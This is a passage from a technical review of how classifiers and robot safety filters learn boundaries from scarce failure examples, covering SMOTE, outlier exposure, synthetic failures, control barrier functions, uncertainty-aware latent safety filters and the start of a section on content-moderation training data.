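For the same reason, SMOTE can't produce examples of a new kind of failure. If a bank's only fraud examples are stolen-card frauds, every synthetic fraud will be a blend of them, and the classifier will still miss nearly all scams.

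When the recorded failures are of several kinds, SMOTE can label safe cases as failures, because it assumes that anything between two failures is also a failure. Suppose a robot's gripper drops an object if it squeezes with less than 3 newtons and crushes it above 9. The engineer has recorded four drops at about 2 newtons and fifty crushes at about 10. Each drop has only three other drops to pair with, so two of its five nearest neighbours among the failures are crushes. About 40% of the synthetic examples made from drops will therefore be spread between 2 and 10 newtons, and three quarters of those will be in the safe range. This means 30% of the examples made from drops will be good grips labelled as failures, which makes the learned boundary too cautious. *Simplicial SMOTE* (2025) points out that the original algorithm ignores the common class when it places synthetic examples.

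*Borderline-SMOTE* does look at the common class. According to *Survey of resampling techniques for improving classification performance in unbalanced datasets* (2016), it checks the nearest examples of either class around each known failure:

- If all of them are safe, it treats the failure as noise and skips it.
- If fewer than half are safe, it skips the failure as too far from the border.
- Otherwise, it blends the failure with nearby failures.

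A second version also blends failures with nearby safe examples but keeps each new point closer to the failure. Both versions concentrate new examples where the classes meet, which makes the boundary more cautious there. *GMOTE* (2021) criticizes the method for misclassifying too many cases of the common class near the border. The noise rule can have the opposite effect, because the first recorded case of a new kind of fraud will probably have only honest payments around it, so Borderline-SMOTE will make no examples from it.

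The measured gains are small. Chawla and colleagues trained decision trees on eight data sets and compared two methods: discarding some safe examples, and doing the same while also adding synthetic unsafe examples made with SMOTE. Even with the best amount of SMOTE for each data set, adding it raised the AUC by only 0.001 to 0.008. On the satellite images with 41 oil slicks, adding three synthetic slicks for each real one lowered the AUC from 0.852 to 0.816.

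Later variants of SMOTE haven't clearly improved on it. Intharah and colleagues found that, in the papers that proposed them, the variants beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But when they tested ten alternatives themselves, using random forests and gradient boosting at fixed settings, none ranked cases better than SMOTE did. Training with SMOTE beat training on the original data in only 34% of comparisons by the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that depends heavily on the cases ranked most suspicious. Yousefimehr, Ghatee and colleagues (2026), in *Data Balancing Strategies*, also conclude that no balancing method is best everywhere.

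### Unrelated data as stand-in failures

Another approach is to train on data that is clearly not part of the safe class, even if it isn't a real failure either. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, started with classifiers that sort images into categories. They added a second term to the training loss:

loss = loss on normal images + 0.5 × loss on outliers.

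The second term is lowest when the classifier gives every category the same probability, so training makes its predictions on outliers less confident. After training, the system flags an image if its most likely category has a low probability.

One classifier learned to sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set into ten categories. The training outliers were other photographs from the web, and the tests used unfamiliar kinds of images, such as textures and house numbers. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, outlier exposure cut the false alarm rate from 34.9% to 9.5%. The method assumes that unseen failures differ from safe cases in some of the same ways as the training outliers do.

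Artificial outliers worked less well than real photographs. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to normal images and used them as outliers, the network memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. They also tried images from a *generative adversarial network*, which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Training on these images raised the false alarm rate from 32.3% to 37.3%, although the AUC improved slightly, from 0.881 to 0.896. Training the same classifier further on real photographs then lowered the false alarm rate to 11.8%.

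The variety of the outliers also mattered. Average precision over all thresholds rose from 78.5% with outliers from ten categories of another photograph collection to 85.1% with thirty categories, but only to 85.3% with fifty.

### How far away the outliers should be

In the bell-curve example, the boundary depends on how far the synthetic failures are from the safe readings. Safe readings are centered on −1 and real failures on +1, but the classifier trains on equal numbers of safe readings and synthetic failures. If both groups have the same spread, the boundary with the fewest training errors is halfway between −1 and the center of the synthetic failures.

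| Center of the stand-ins | Boundary | Miss rate on real failures | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 7% | 31% |
| +1, like real failures | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| +3 | 1 | 50% | 2.3% |
| +7 | 3 | 98% | 0.003% |

Distant stand-ins are so easy to recognize that the classifier can leave a wide gap around the safe readings, and real failures fall into that gap. Stand-ins that are closer to the safe readings than real failures are push the boundary into the safe region and cause false alarms. Only the second row's boundary is best for real failures when they are as common as safe cases, or rarer but proportionally worse to miss.

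If the classifier uses a single reading, an engineer who has some real failures could correct the other rows by moving the threshold. Poor synthetic examples can also make a classifier with many features rely on the wrong ones, and moving the threshold cannot fix that.

In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) use the same model with any number of features. They prove that, if an attacker can alter each input slightly, errors increase as the outliers move further out than the real failures. They also show that the outliers need variety, because a classifier trained with outliers on only one side of the safe data draws a flat boundary there and misses failures on the other side. If the outliers surround the safe data evenly, the best boundary is a sphere at half their distance, much like the one Tax and Duin's one-class method draws.

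Mirzaei and colleagues make varied outliers that are close to normal examples, starting from the name of a normal object, such as "screw". They look up related words, such as "nail", and add descriptions of damage, such as "broken screw". An image generator alters photographs of normal objects to match these words, and a filter removes any result that still looks normal. The method therefore relies on failures resembling things people can name from the normal label.

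They compared this with other sources of outliers on six data sets that included clothing, medical scans and manufactured products.

| Outliers used in training | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.548 |
| Output of a generator that stopped training early | 0.563 |
| Images generated from unlikely points in a text-and-image model | 0.624 |
| Normal images mixed with unrelated photographs | 0.626 |
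| Images generated from sparse regions of the normal data | 0.642 |
| Unrelated photographs from the ImageNet collection | 0.766 |
| Normal images altered to match related words | 0.851 |

Of the six artificial sources, only Mirzaei and colleagues' own did better than ordinary photographs of unrelated things. Outliers from the generator that stopped early were harmful, giving an AUC of 0.295 on CIFAR-10, which means the detector usually rated normal images as more anomalous than unfamiliar ones. On the manufactured products, even the best artificial source did worse than the unrelated photographs, with an AUC of 0.615 compared with 0.646. All these detectors were also trained to resist deliberate manipulation, which tends to lower their AUC on ordinary images, so the differences between rows are more informative than the values.

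Other experiments mostly agree that outliers help more when they are closer to the normal data. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) trained classifiers with three sets of outliers and tested them on a fourth set of images. Generated images that resembled the normal ones helped most, and photographs of house numbers helped least. But when Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the most difficult outliers, their detector got better at the hardest cases and slightly worse at obvious ones, such as pure noise.

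Outlier exposure can also make a system worse at handling harmless changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested classifiers on images of familiar categories under changed conditions. Those trained with outlier exposure were over 10% less accurate than those trained without it. The paper attributes this to the method teaching a classifier to be unsure about a very large range of inputs, including some legitimate ones. Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen the weight of the second term so that accuracy barely changed, but they measured accuracy on images like those in training. A robot trained this way could therefore raise more false alarms on a new kind of floor, even if tests on familiar floors showed no change.

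### Sampling the edge of the safe data

A *virtual outlier* is a synthetic example that consists only of feature values, with no corresponding image. *VOS* (2022) generates virtual outliers from the safe data alone. It assumes that a network's features for each category follow a multidimensional bell curve. It estimates these curves, draws random points from them and keeps only the least likely points as outliers for training.

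If the program keeps the least likely 1% of its draws and the estimated curve is accurate, 1% of safe cases lie in the region it labels unsafe. The engineer has to choose that percentage, like *ν* in the one-class methods, without knowing where failures occur.

The bell-curve assumption can also fail. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023) avoids it by finding safe examples unusually far from their neighbours, which are probably near the edge of the safe data, and drawing new points around them. *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* (2023) learns the shape of the safe data with a more flexible model. In its experiments, generating more candidates and keeping only the least likely one improved detection, but with too many candidates, the one kept was so far from the safe data that the detector learned little about the boundary. Keeping several candidates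 also hurt detection, because some lay well inside the safe data.

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) argues that virtual outliers may not resemble real anomalies and can overlap with normal cases if the network's features don't separate the two. It proposes creating outliers along feature directions in which normal cases hardly vary. For example, if a part always sits within a millimetre of the same place, a shift of 5 millimetres would be suspicious even though the image looks almost normal. This assumes that the features record the shift. If an encoder drops an obstacle's position, as the planner's does in the maze experiment, none of its feature directions represent that position.

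### Treating unvisited states as unsafe

Robot designers often have recordings of experts who never fail. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) surround these recordings with artificial unsafe examples. They use these examples to learn a *control barrier function*, which gives each state a number that is positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. The robot must also always have an action that keeps the number from falling below zero, which the designers check with a known model of how the robot moves.

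The method draws a small ball around every state the experts visited. The union of these balls is the region that may count as safe. The method then fills a thin layer just outside this region with sample points labelled unsafe. Training requires the function to be at least some positive value at the experts' states and at most −*γ* at the sample points.

The samples have to be close enough together to leave no gaps. If the function can change by at most *L* per metre and every place in the layer is within *r* metres of a sample, the function there is at most

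−*γ* + *L* × *r*

which is negative whenever *r* is less than *γ*/*L*. With a *γ* of 0.1 and an *L* of 2, every place in the layer must be within 5 centimetres of a sample. Robey and colleagues warn that the requirements can conflict. The function has to change from positive to negative over a short distance without being too steep, and if the required values are too large, the region it certifies as safe may become very small.

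This makes the boundary too cautious wherever experts stay well away from danger. In the earlier example, a robot driving towards a wall at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop. If the experts always braked at least 5 metres from the wall, and the balls have a radius of half a metre, the boundary at that speed will be 4.5 to 5 metres away. The robot will stay out of 2.5 to 3 metres of safe space. With a radius of 4 metres, the region could reach to within 1 metre of the wall and include states from which a crash is unavoidable. Robey and colleagues rule this out by requiring the region to lie inside the true safe set, but the designer must know something about that set to check this.

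A weaker assumption is that a place is unsafe if experts avoid it even though crossing it would help them complete the task. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) combines safe demonstrations with a second controller that completes the task but may be unsafe. If that controller takes a shortcut the experts avoid, the shortcut is probably unsafe. This comparison provides no evidence about places that neither the experts nor the controller has a reason to visit. The method can also be wrong if the experts avoided the shortcut out of habit.

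### Staging failures in simulation

Designers can also change a successful run until it fails. *Guardian* (2025) does this automatically with recordings from 52 simulated tasks and from real robots. It splits each recording into steps and alters them to create planning and execution errors.

*Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) changes the robot's actions and uses a world model to generate a video of what would happen. It defines four types of failure: the gripper closes late, closes too weakly, opens when it shouldn't, or moves to the wrong place. Automatic checks remove videos that are physically implausible or don't show a failure. A detector trained on these videos can learn how the four types look in many scenes, but a fifth type, such as a cable catching on the table, would be missing from its training data.

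In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) start from real failures instead of a list. Their two-armed robot picks up a reel of electronic parts, passes it from one hand to the other and puts it on a stack. They take the robot's movements from a recorded failure, insert them into a successful recording with a different scene, and have a world model generate the resulting video. The reel may fall somewhere new or not fall at all, so they label each video by what it shows. They selected 75 failures from 108 attempts, and six of the 75 were a different kind of failure from the one they intended.

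They then trained a detector with and without the synthetic videos and tested it on 74 real runs from a separate session. Thirty-three of the runs contained 36 failures in total.

| Training data | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None from this task | 25 of 36 | 41 of 41 | 0.04 |
| 66 real recordings | 28 of 36 | 5 of 41 | 0.41 |
| The same, plus 75 synthetic failures | 33 of 36 | 0 of 41 | 0.51 |

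The synthetic failures reduced both misses and false alarms, which moving the threshold alone can't do, so the detector must have ranked the runs better. This is good evidence that staged failures can help, and the detector was compared with the best of several trained on real data. But the numbers are small, so the five extra detections could be partly luck, and a detector with no false alarms in 41 runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 7%.

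The result also depends on new failures resembling old ones. The test contained the same three kinds of failure as the training data: missing the reel, letting it slip and dropping it between hands. Santhosh and colleagues' method reuses recorded movements, so it can show an old mistake in a new scene but can't generate a mistake the robot has never made.

### Harmful text written by language models

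Moderation teams can use a language model to write the threats, scams or dangerous requests that they lack. The prompts determine which kinds of harm the classifier learns from and affect where its boundary falls. If the model writes only blatant examples, like the stand-ins at +3 in the earlier table, the classifier will miss many subtler harmful messages. If the model has been trained to avoid harmful content, it may write mild versions instead. Labelling those as harmful pulls the boundary towards ordinary messages, which can make moderation too strict.

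A classifier can also learn to recognize whether a person or a language model wrote a message. Suppose each message has two scores, both with a standard deviation of 1. Harmful content raises the first score by 2, and machine writing raises the second by 4. The team trains a linear classifier on equal numbers of harmful messages from a language model and harmless messages from people.

| Who wrote the harmless training messages | Misses on machine-written harm | Misses on harm written by people | False alarms on people's harmless messages |
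|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.3% | 91% | 1.3% |
| The same language model | 16% | 16% | 16% |

The first classifier relies mostly on style. It does very well on test data of the same kind but misses nine in ten harmful messages written by people. In the second row, both classes have the same style, so the classifier has to use the content. The figures in this example are invented, but Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar weakness in real text classifiers. Detection of unfamiliar text improved significantly when they edited the outliers to look more like the normal text. Without this editing, they say, a network can separate the two sets by easy cues and never learn the differences that matter.

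Better generators don't necessarily solve the problem. Intharah and colleagues say there is little independent evidence on generators that learn from data, even for tables, where researchers have used adversarial networks, diffusion models and language models. They cite Sakho and colleagues, who compared ten rebalancing methods, including some deep generators, on 13 tables. On most of the tables, a strong classifier trained on the original data was competitive with all ten methods.

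### Keeping synthetic failures out of the test

Synthetic examples can make a test misleading even when the test cases are real. If an engineer runs SMOTE before setting aside the test data, some training examples will be blends of failures that later appear in the test. Intharah and colleagues mention more than 20 studies predicting premature birth whose near-perfect results fell sharply when other researchers set aside the test data first. Intharah's team estimates from a sample of published applications that 37% create synthetic examples before setting aside the test data. Santhosh and colleagues avoided this mistake by making their videos only from training recordings and testing on a separate session.

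Leaving out one known kind of failure can test a generator's assumption, as it does for the one-class methods. If the assumption holds, synthetic examples made from the other kinds should help the classifier catch the missing one. This test requires real failures, and so does setting a threshold. However many synthetic frauds a bank has, it still needs 149 real ones to be 95% sure of missing at most 2% of fraud.

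## Where do boundaries fall when robots learn from few failures?

Robot designers rarely have 149 real failures to test with, but unlike banks, they can compute the true edge of the safe set in a simulator and compare a learned boundary with it directly. In such comparisons, boundaries learned from few failures are often too permissive, probably because the training data never covered the dangerous states. A low share of failures in the data seems to matter less.

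### The three parts of a learned safety filter

A learned safety filter, which replaces a robot's proposed action when it looks unsafe, usually has three parts:

- a failure classifier, which gives each state a score that is negative if a failure has happened and positive if not;
- a world model, which predicts the next state for any action;
- a value function, which combines the two to mark the states from which the robot can no longer avoid failing.

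High numbers mean safe here, the reverse of the fraud scores. If the robot relies on cameras, all three parts work with an encoder's output, called the *latent state*. The value of a state *z* is

*V*(*z*) = min(*ℓ*(*z*), max *V*(*z*′))

where *ℓ*(*z*) is the classifier's score, *z*′ is the state the world model predicts after an action, and the maximum is over all possible actions. *V* is therefore the worst score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If *V* is negative, failure is unavoidable. The filter allows an action if the next state's value is above a small threshold, and otherwise substitutes the safest action it knows.

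An error in any of the parts moves the boundary. For example, the earlier robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second and needs 2 metres to stop.

| Source of error | Error | Distance at which the filter brakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2 m |
| Failure classifier | places the wall 30 cm too far away | 1.7 m |
| World model | predicts brakes twice as strong | 1 m |
| World model | predicts brakes 20% too weak | 2.5 m |
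| Value function | looks only one second ahead | 1.5 m |

These errors can make the filter too strict or too permissive, but the maximum in the formula makes permissive errors more likely. Suppose a robot has ten possible actions, all of which lead to failure and have a true value of −1. If the estimated values have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten estimates will be +0.54 on average, and the filter would treat the state as safe about 82% of the time. More data about the ten actions would shrink the errors, but nothing corrects them for actions that nobody has tried.

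A good failure classifier is not enough to make a good safety filter. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares filters built on several image networks. In one task, a simulated humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. Without a filter, the hand touched the bowl for an average of 5.0 time steps per run. The filter built on one network allowed 5.3 steps of contact, even though its classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the true failure labels. Another network's filter allowed only 0.4 steps, with a correlation of 0.45.

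The world model also made a large difference. A filter based on a third network allowed 1.9 steps of contact when it evaluated each proposed action directly, but 8.1 when it evaluated the next state its world model predicted, which is worse than having no filter.

### A simulated car with few recorded failures

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) provides the most direct test of scarce failures. A simulated car moves at a constant 1 metre per second and has to steer around a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. The researchers knew exactly how the car moves, so they could compute every state from which a collision is unavoidable and check the learned boundary against the true one.

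Seo and colleagues always included 1,000 expert runs in the training data, none of which entered an unsafe state. They added between 0 and 1,000 runs with random steering, some of which entered one. They compared a plain filter with one that also treats uncertain predictions as failures. The last two columns give balanced accuracy.

| Random runs added | Unsafe share of training data | Plain filter | Uncertainty-aware filter |
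|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 8.9% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 15% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With no unsafe examples, the plain filter did no better than a rule that calls every state safe. Its failure classifier was 82% accurate, but calling every position safe would be right about 80% of the time, because the obstacle covers about a fifth of the arena.

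The plain filter got worse when the number of random runs rose from 50 to 100. This is probably chance variation between training runs, since the failure classifier's accuracy also fell, from 0.91 to 0.89. Differences of a few points elsewhere in the table may also be due to chance, but the gap between the two filters is large in the first four rows and absent in the last two.

Balanced accuracy doesn't reveal whether a boundary is permissive or cautious. For the version with 50 random runs, Seo and colleagues also give a "false positive rate" of 0.30 for the plain filter and 0.05 for the other. In fraud detection, a false positive is a false alarm. Here the positive class is "safe", so a false positive is an unsafe state that the filter calls safe, which is a miss. A second experiment confirms this reading, because the rate rose when the researchers made the filter flag fewer states. (In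 their discussion of calibration, they use "false positive" differently, for a familiar prediction that the filter mistakes for an unfamiliar one.)

The false alarm rates follow from the miss rates and the balanced accuracies.

| Filter | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Safe runs from 181 difficult starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30% | about 2% | 63% |
| Uncertainty-aware | 5% | about 7% | 82% |

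The plain boundary was therefore much more permissive than the true one. The difficult starts were safe states with the car pointing at the obstacle. Testing only typical starts would not have revealed the problem, because over all of the roughly 10,000 safe starting states, the plain filter kept the car safe in 98% of runs and the other filter in 97%.

### Treating uncertain predictions as failures

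The plain filter can miss unsafe states because its world model makes confident but false predictions about places it has no data on. In one demonstration, the car drove into a failure zone missing from the training data, and the model's predicted images then showed the car jumping to a safe position. A value function trained on such predictions will classify the failure zone as escapable.

Seo and colleagues detect these predictions with an *ensemble*, a group of networks that each learn to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree on familiar situations, where they all had data, and to disagree on unfamiliar ones. The uncertainty of a prediction is

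*u* = *H*(combined prediction) − average *H*(each network's prediction)

where *H* measures how spread out a prediction is. If the outcome is random but familiar, every network gives a similarly wide prediction, so the two terms nearly cancel. If the networks make different predictions, the combined one is much wider than each of them and *u* is large.

The filter then replaces the failure score *ℓ*(*z*) with

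min(*ℓ*(*z*), *κ* × (*ε* − *u*))

where *κ* is a positive constant and *ε* is the highest acceptable uncertainty. A prediction with *u* above *ε* gets a negative score and counts as a failure. The value function then steers the robot away from that situation, and also from any state that would leave it no other way out.

The researchers set *ε* by conformal calibration on held-out runs of the same kind as the training data. For the car, at least 95% of new runs of this kind should have at most 5% of their predictions above *ε*. Like calibration on successful runs, this does not limit misses.

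In a second experiment with the car, the boundary learned from safe data alone was good, but a modest error in *ε* would have made it miss most unsafe states. This time the failure zones were two strips along the sides of the arena, and none of the 1,000 training runs entered them. With the calibrated *ε*, the filter missed 5% of unsafe states and flagged 7% of safe ones. Lowering *ε* by 0.3 changed these figures to 3% and 15%, and raising it by 0.3 changed them to 56% and 1%.

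The results also depend on what the method checks for novelty. One alternative checked only whether the predicted state resembled the training data and ignored the action that led to it. It missed 44% of unsafe states, because a wrong prediction can still resemble the training data.

Unfamiliar states aren't always dangerous. In the test with the round obstacle, the car could leave the arena safely, but the training data didn't cover the area outside. The researchers tracked the car's true position and switched off the uncertainty penalty outside the arena so that the filter wouldn't treat that area as a failure. Designers can make this correction only if they know which unfamiliar places are safe.

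### The price in unfinished tasks

Seo and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The filters learned from 3,000 runs by a controller trained through trial and error. The researchers tested the filters with that controller and with one that imitates successful runs, first on standard blocks and then on blocks of varying size, weight and friction. Each table cell gives the share of runs that failed, then the share that ran out of time.

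| Controller and blocks | No filter | Plain filter | Uncertainty-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error, standard | 41%, 1% | 30%, 1% | 20%, 8% |
| Imitation, standard | 44%, 4% | 51%, 7% | 15%, 28% |
| Trial and error, varied | 52%, 0% | 49%, 0% | 22%, 14% |
| Imitation, varied | 58%, 25% | 62%, 20% | 31%, 31% |

The uncertainty-aware filter had the fewest failures in every row but usually left more tasks unfinished. The share of runs that succeeded safely still rose in every row, for example from 58% to 72% in the first. In that row, the uncertainty-aware filter intervened in 38% of time steps, compared with 7% for the plain filter. Many failures remained with both filters, and the plain filter made failures more common when used with the imitating controller.

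How the ensemble measures uncertainty affects how many tasks go unfinished. In the first row's setting, a version that didn't separate randomness from unfamiliarity had a slightly lower failure rate (18%) but left 28% of tasks unfinished. A filter that learned only from successful runs had a 28% failure rate, so both the recorded failures and the uncertainty measure were useful.

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top without knocking the tower down. The training data had 480 successful runs, 90 failures and 150 runs in which the robot didn't touch the tower, so one run in eight was a failure. The researchers then replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse. The tower still collapsed in 82% of the replays with the plain filter, even though they had set it to intervene earlier than usual. It collapsed in 8% with the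 uncertainty-aware filter.

This is a large difference, but every replayed sequence was dangerous, so the test measures only misses, not false alarms. A person steering the arm could still tilt and pull blocks with the filter on, but the researchers don't report how often the filter blocked harmless moves. They also used the same arrangement of blocks throughout.

### Lowering the value of unfamiliar states

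A filter can also learn to treat unfamiliar states cautiously without measuring uncertainty. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) does this with a control barrier function, the kind that Robey and colleagues learned from expert recordings. The function is positive for safe states, and the filter changes an action only as much as needed to keep the function's value from falling too fast.

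Unlike Robey and colleagues, Tabbara and Sibai don't label any artificial states as unsafe. They start from each safe state in the data, sample random actions and predict where each would lead. They then add a term to the training loss:

*τ* × ln(sum of e^(*B*(*x*′)/*τ*))

where *B*(*x*′) is the function's value at a predicted state and *τ* is a positive setting. For small *τ*, this is close to the highest value among the predicted states, so training pushes down whichever of them looks safest. Other terms keep the recorded safe states positive. Where predicted states overlap with recorded ones, these terms largely hold their value up, and the states that sink furthest are those the data doesn't cover.

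The researchers tested this on three simulated robots. One uses camera images to navigate around an obstacle, and the other two, Swimmer and Hopper, have to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. The table compares their filter with the same filter without the extra term, and with an earlier method that labels states as unsafe if they follow from unusual actions. The navigation figures are averages for two controllers that imitate recorded runs. The Swimmer and Hopper figures are the average number of time steps above the speed limit per run, for five controllers.

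| Filter | Navigation: runs with a collision | Navigation: runs reaching the goal | Swimmer: unsafe steps | Hopper: unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 95% | 30 | 15 |
| Without the extra term | 11% | 73% | 47 | 8 |
| With the extra term | 0% | 90% | 12 | 6 |
| Unusual states labelled unsafe | 12% | 97% | 102 | 45 |

The extra term reduced collisions and also let more runs reach the goal, so it did more than make the boundary more cautious. On Swimmer and Hopper, it barely affected the reward for speed. In a simpler version of the navigation task, where the filter received the robot's exact position, it prevented every collision with or without the term. Tabbara and Sibai selected the best settings for each trained model on Swimmer and Hopper, so those figures probably overstate performance somewhat.

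They also tried labelling a state as unsafe whenever a random action could lead to it. This gave the filter a huge number of unsafe examples, but the average number of unsafe steps on Swimmer rose to more than 130, over four times as many as with no filter. A shortage of unsafe labels can't explain that result. Many of the artificial examples lay right next to recorded safe states, so the network received contradictory labels.

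### Limiting how steeply the score changes

A failure classifier trained on yes-or-no labels tends to jump from a high score to a low one at the edge of the failure zone. States outside the zone all get about the same score, so a filter can't detect which actions bring the robot closer to danger until the robot is almost there. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) smooths the score. The paper calls this score a "margin", but it isn't the distance to the nearest training examples.

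They prove that

*L*_V ≤ *L*_ℓ × max(1, (1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γL*_f))

where *L*_V and *L*_ℓ are the steepest slopes of the value function and the failure score. *L*_f measures how far apart nearby states can move in one step, and *γ* is a number below 1 that gives distant failures less weight. A gently sloping score therefore guarantees a value function whose slope is also limited. The proof requires *γL*_f to be below 1. When *γ* is close to 1, as it usually is for safety, this excludes systems in which nearby states drift apart noticeably.

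To limit the slope, the researchers take points on straight lines between safe and failed examples and penalize the classifier when its slope there differs from a chosen value. The penalty needs no extra labels. On a simulated car with two obstacles, it reduced the largest jump in the score within a run from an average of 1.2 to 0.17. The failure classifier's F1 score barely changed, from 0.981 to 0.991, so the edge of the failure zone stayed almost where it was.

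The main benefit was gentler corrections. With the smooth score, a filter that switches fully to a safe action changed the steering by an average of 2.0 radians per second when it intervened, while a barrier filter, which searches for the smallest sufficient change, averaged 1.1. With the ordinary score, the averages were 1.5 and 1.3. The car avoided collisions in all 100 runs with the smooth score and in 97 with the ordinary one, a difference that could be due to chance.

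Gentler corrections mattered more on a real robot that had to lift an open bag of sweets. Nakamura and colleagues ran each filter 60 times, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, ordinary score | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, smooth score | 0% | 20% | 80% |

No spills in 60 runs is consistent with a true spill rate of up to 5%, by the rule of three. All three filters seem to have been cautious enough, and the smooth score removed about two thirds of the stalls.

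Nakamura and colleagues also improved the training data for the barrier filters in these runs. A value function usually learns from the actions of the safe fallback controller, which may never grasp the bag, so the filter has to evaluate actions that were not in its training data. They therefore took half of the training runs from a controller that was trying to do the task. In a separate test with a scripted unsafe lift, a filter trained without those runs allowed erratic movements and spilled the sweets in 20% of trials.

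### Rare failures or unvisited states?

The simulated car results can't separate these two explanations, because each batch of random runs raised both the share and the number of unsafe examples and also took the car to places the experts had avoided. Better evidence comes from studies in which failures were common.

In the block task, the controller that supplied the training data failed in 41% of unfiltered test runs, so failures were probably common in the data as well. The plain filter still prevented only about a quarter of the test failures. Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures prevented about half, which suggests that many of the failures the plain filter missed came from situations the data didn't cover.

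Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, trained a wheeled robot to avoid pedestrians using 40 minutes of recordings, about 25 of them from failed runs. A standard barrier function succeeded in 14 of 30 test runs, and their method succeeded in 28. Their method labels an uncertain state as safe only if some action leads from there to a state that is both safe and familiar. Its two failures happened when pedestrians moved in ways missing from the recordings. The standard barrier often made the robot loop or take long detours, so some of its errors were too cautious. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its training objective, which has to fit even the most timid of the recorded actions.

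A boundary can also be too permissive because the sensors don't capture what matters, as with the missing block position in the maze experiment. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested a robot tilting an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. One world model was trained on camera images and another on images and touch. About a quarter of the held-out sequences were unsafe, so failures weren't rare. But in tests with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. The model with touch did so only once in 50 trials.

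Kim and colleagues then calibrated both filters on 50 spills, aiming for a miss rate of 12%. In new tests, both let the robot spill rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter blocked 82% of attempts and the other blocked 40%. Moving the threshold had made the camera-only filter's permissive boundary very cautious, because full and empty bottles looked the same on camera.

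In another of their experiments, a robot had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. A camera-only filter tended to intervene earlier than one with a thermal camera, so its boundary was not too permissive. It still left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials because its fallback controller hadn't learned that lifting the pan would help. Someone who looked only at the number of failures would have wrongly blamed the boundary.

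These studies suggest that permissive robot boundaries come mainly from missing coverage and missing information. Rarity still contributes, since a robot that almost never fails will have visited few dangerous states. Rarity may also tilt errors toward misses, because a network trained almost entirely on safe labels is unlikely to give a new state a low score. The plain car filter's 30% misses and 2% false alarms fit this explanation.

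An experiment with the simulated car could separate the effect of a low unsafe share from the effect of missing coverage. The largest data set had 2,000 runs and an unsafe share of 15%. Adding about 18,000 expert runs would keep all the unsafe examples but reduce their share to 1.5%, the same as in the version with only 50 random runs. The plain filter's balanced accuracy should then fall from 0.97 towards 0.84 if the low share itself moves the boundary, or stay near 0.97 if missing coverage does.

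## Do content moderation systems end up too permissive or too strict?

Unlike robot designers, moderation teams can often find more unsafe examples by searching their traffic. Harmful content is therefore usually far more common in their training data than in the messages the system checks. This *enrichment* can have the opposite effect to rarity, making the system more likely to flag harmless messages. Moderation systems do wrongly flag many harmless messages, mostly ones that look harmful. Missing harmful messages is the bigger problem in rare categories and in languages with little training data.

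Tests of content moderation compare a classifier's decisions with labels that people assigned under a written policy, because text has no physical limit comparable to a robot's stopping distance. Policies differ, so the same decision can be a miss under one company's policy and correct under another's.

### How harmful content becomes common in training data

Markov, Zhang and colleagues described the system behind OpenAI's 2022 moderation service in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2023). In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so labelling 10,000 random prompts would have produced about four examples of self-harm and two of hateful threats.

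The team started with public data sets and with texts that the language model GPT-3 wrote to order. It then improved the classifier through *active learning*, which repeats three steps:

1. Score a large random sample of recent traffic with the current classifier.
2. Pick some messages at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. Have people label these messages, and retrain the classifier on them.

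To test this, Markov and colleagues trained two classifiers from the same 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, they added about 2,000 messages from a pool of 500,000, using active learning for one classifier and random selection for the other.

| Category | Share of random picks | Share of active-learning picks |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.5% |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.4% |
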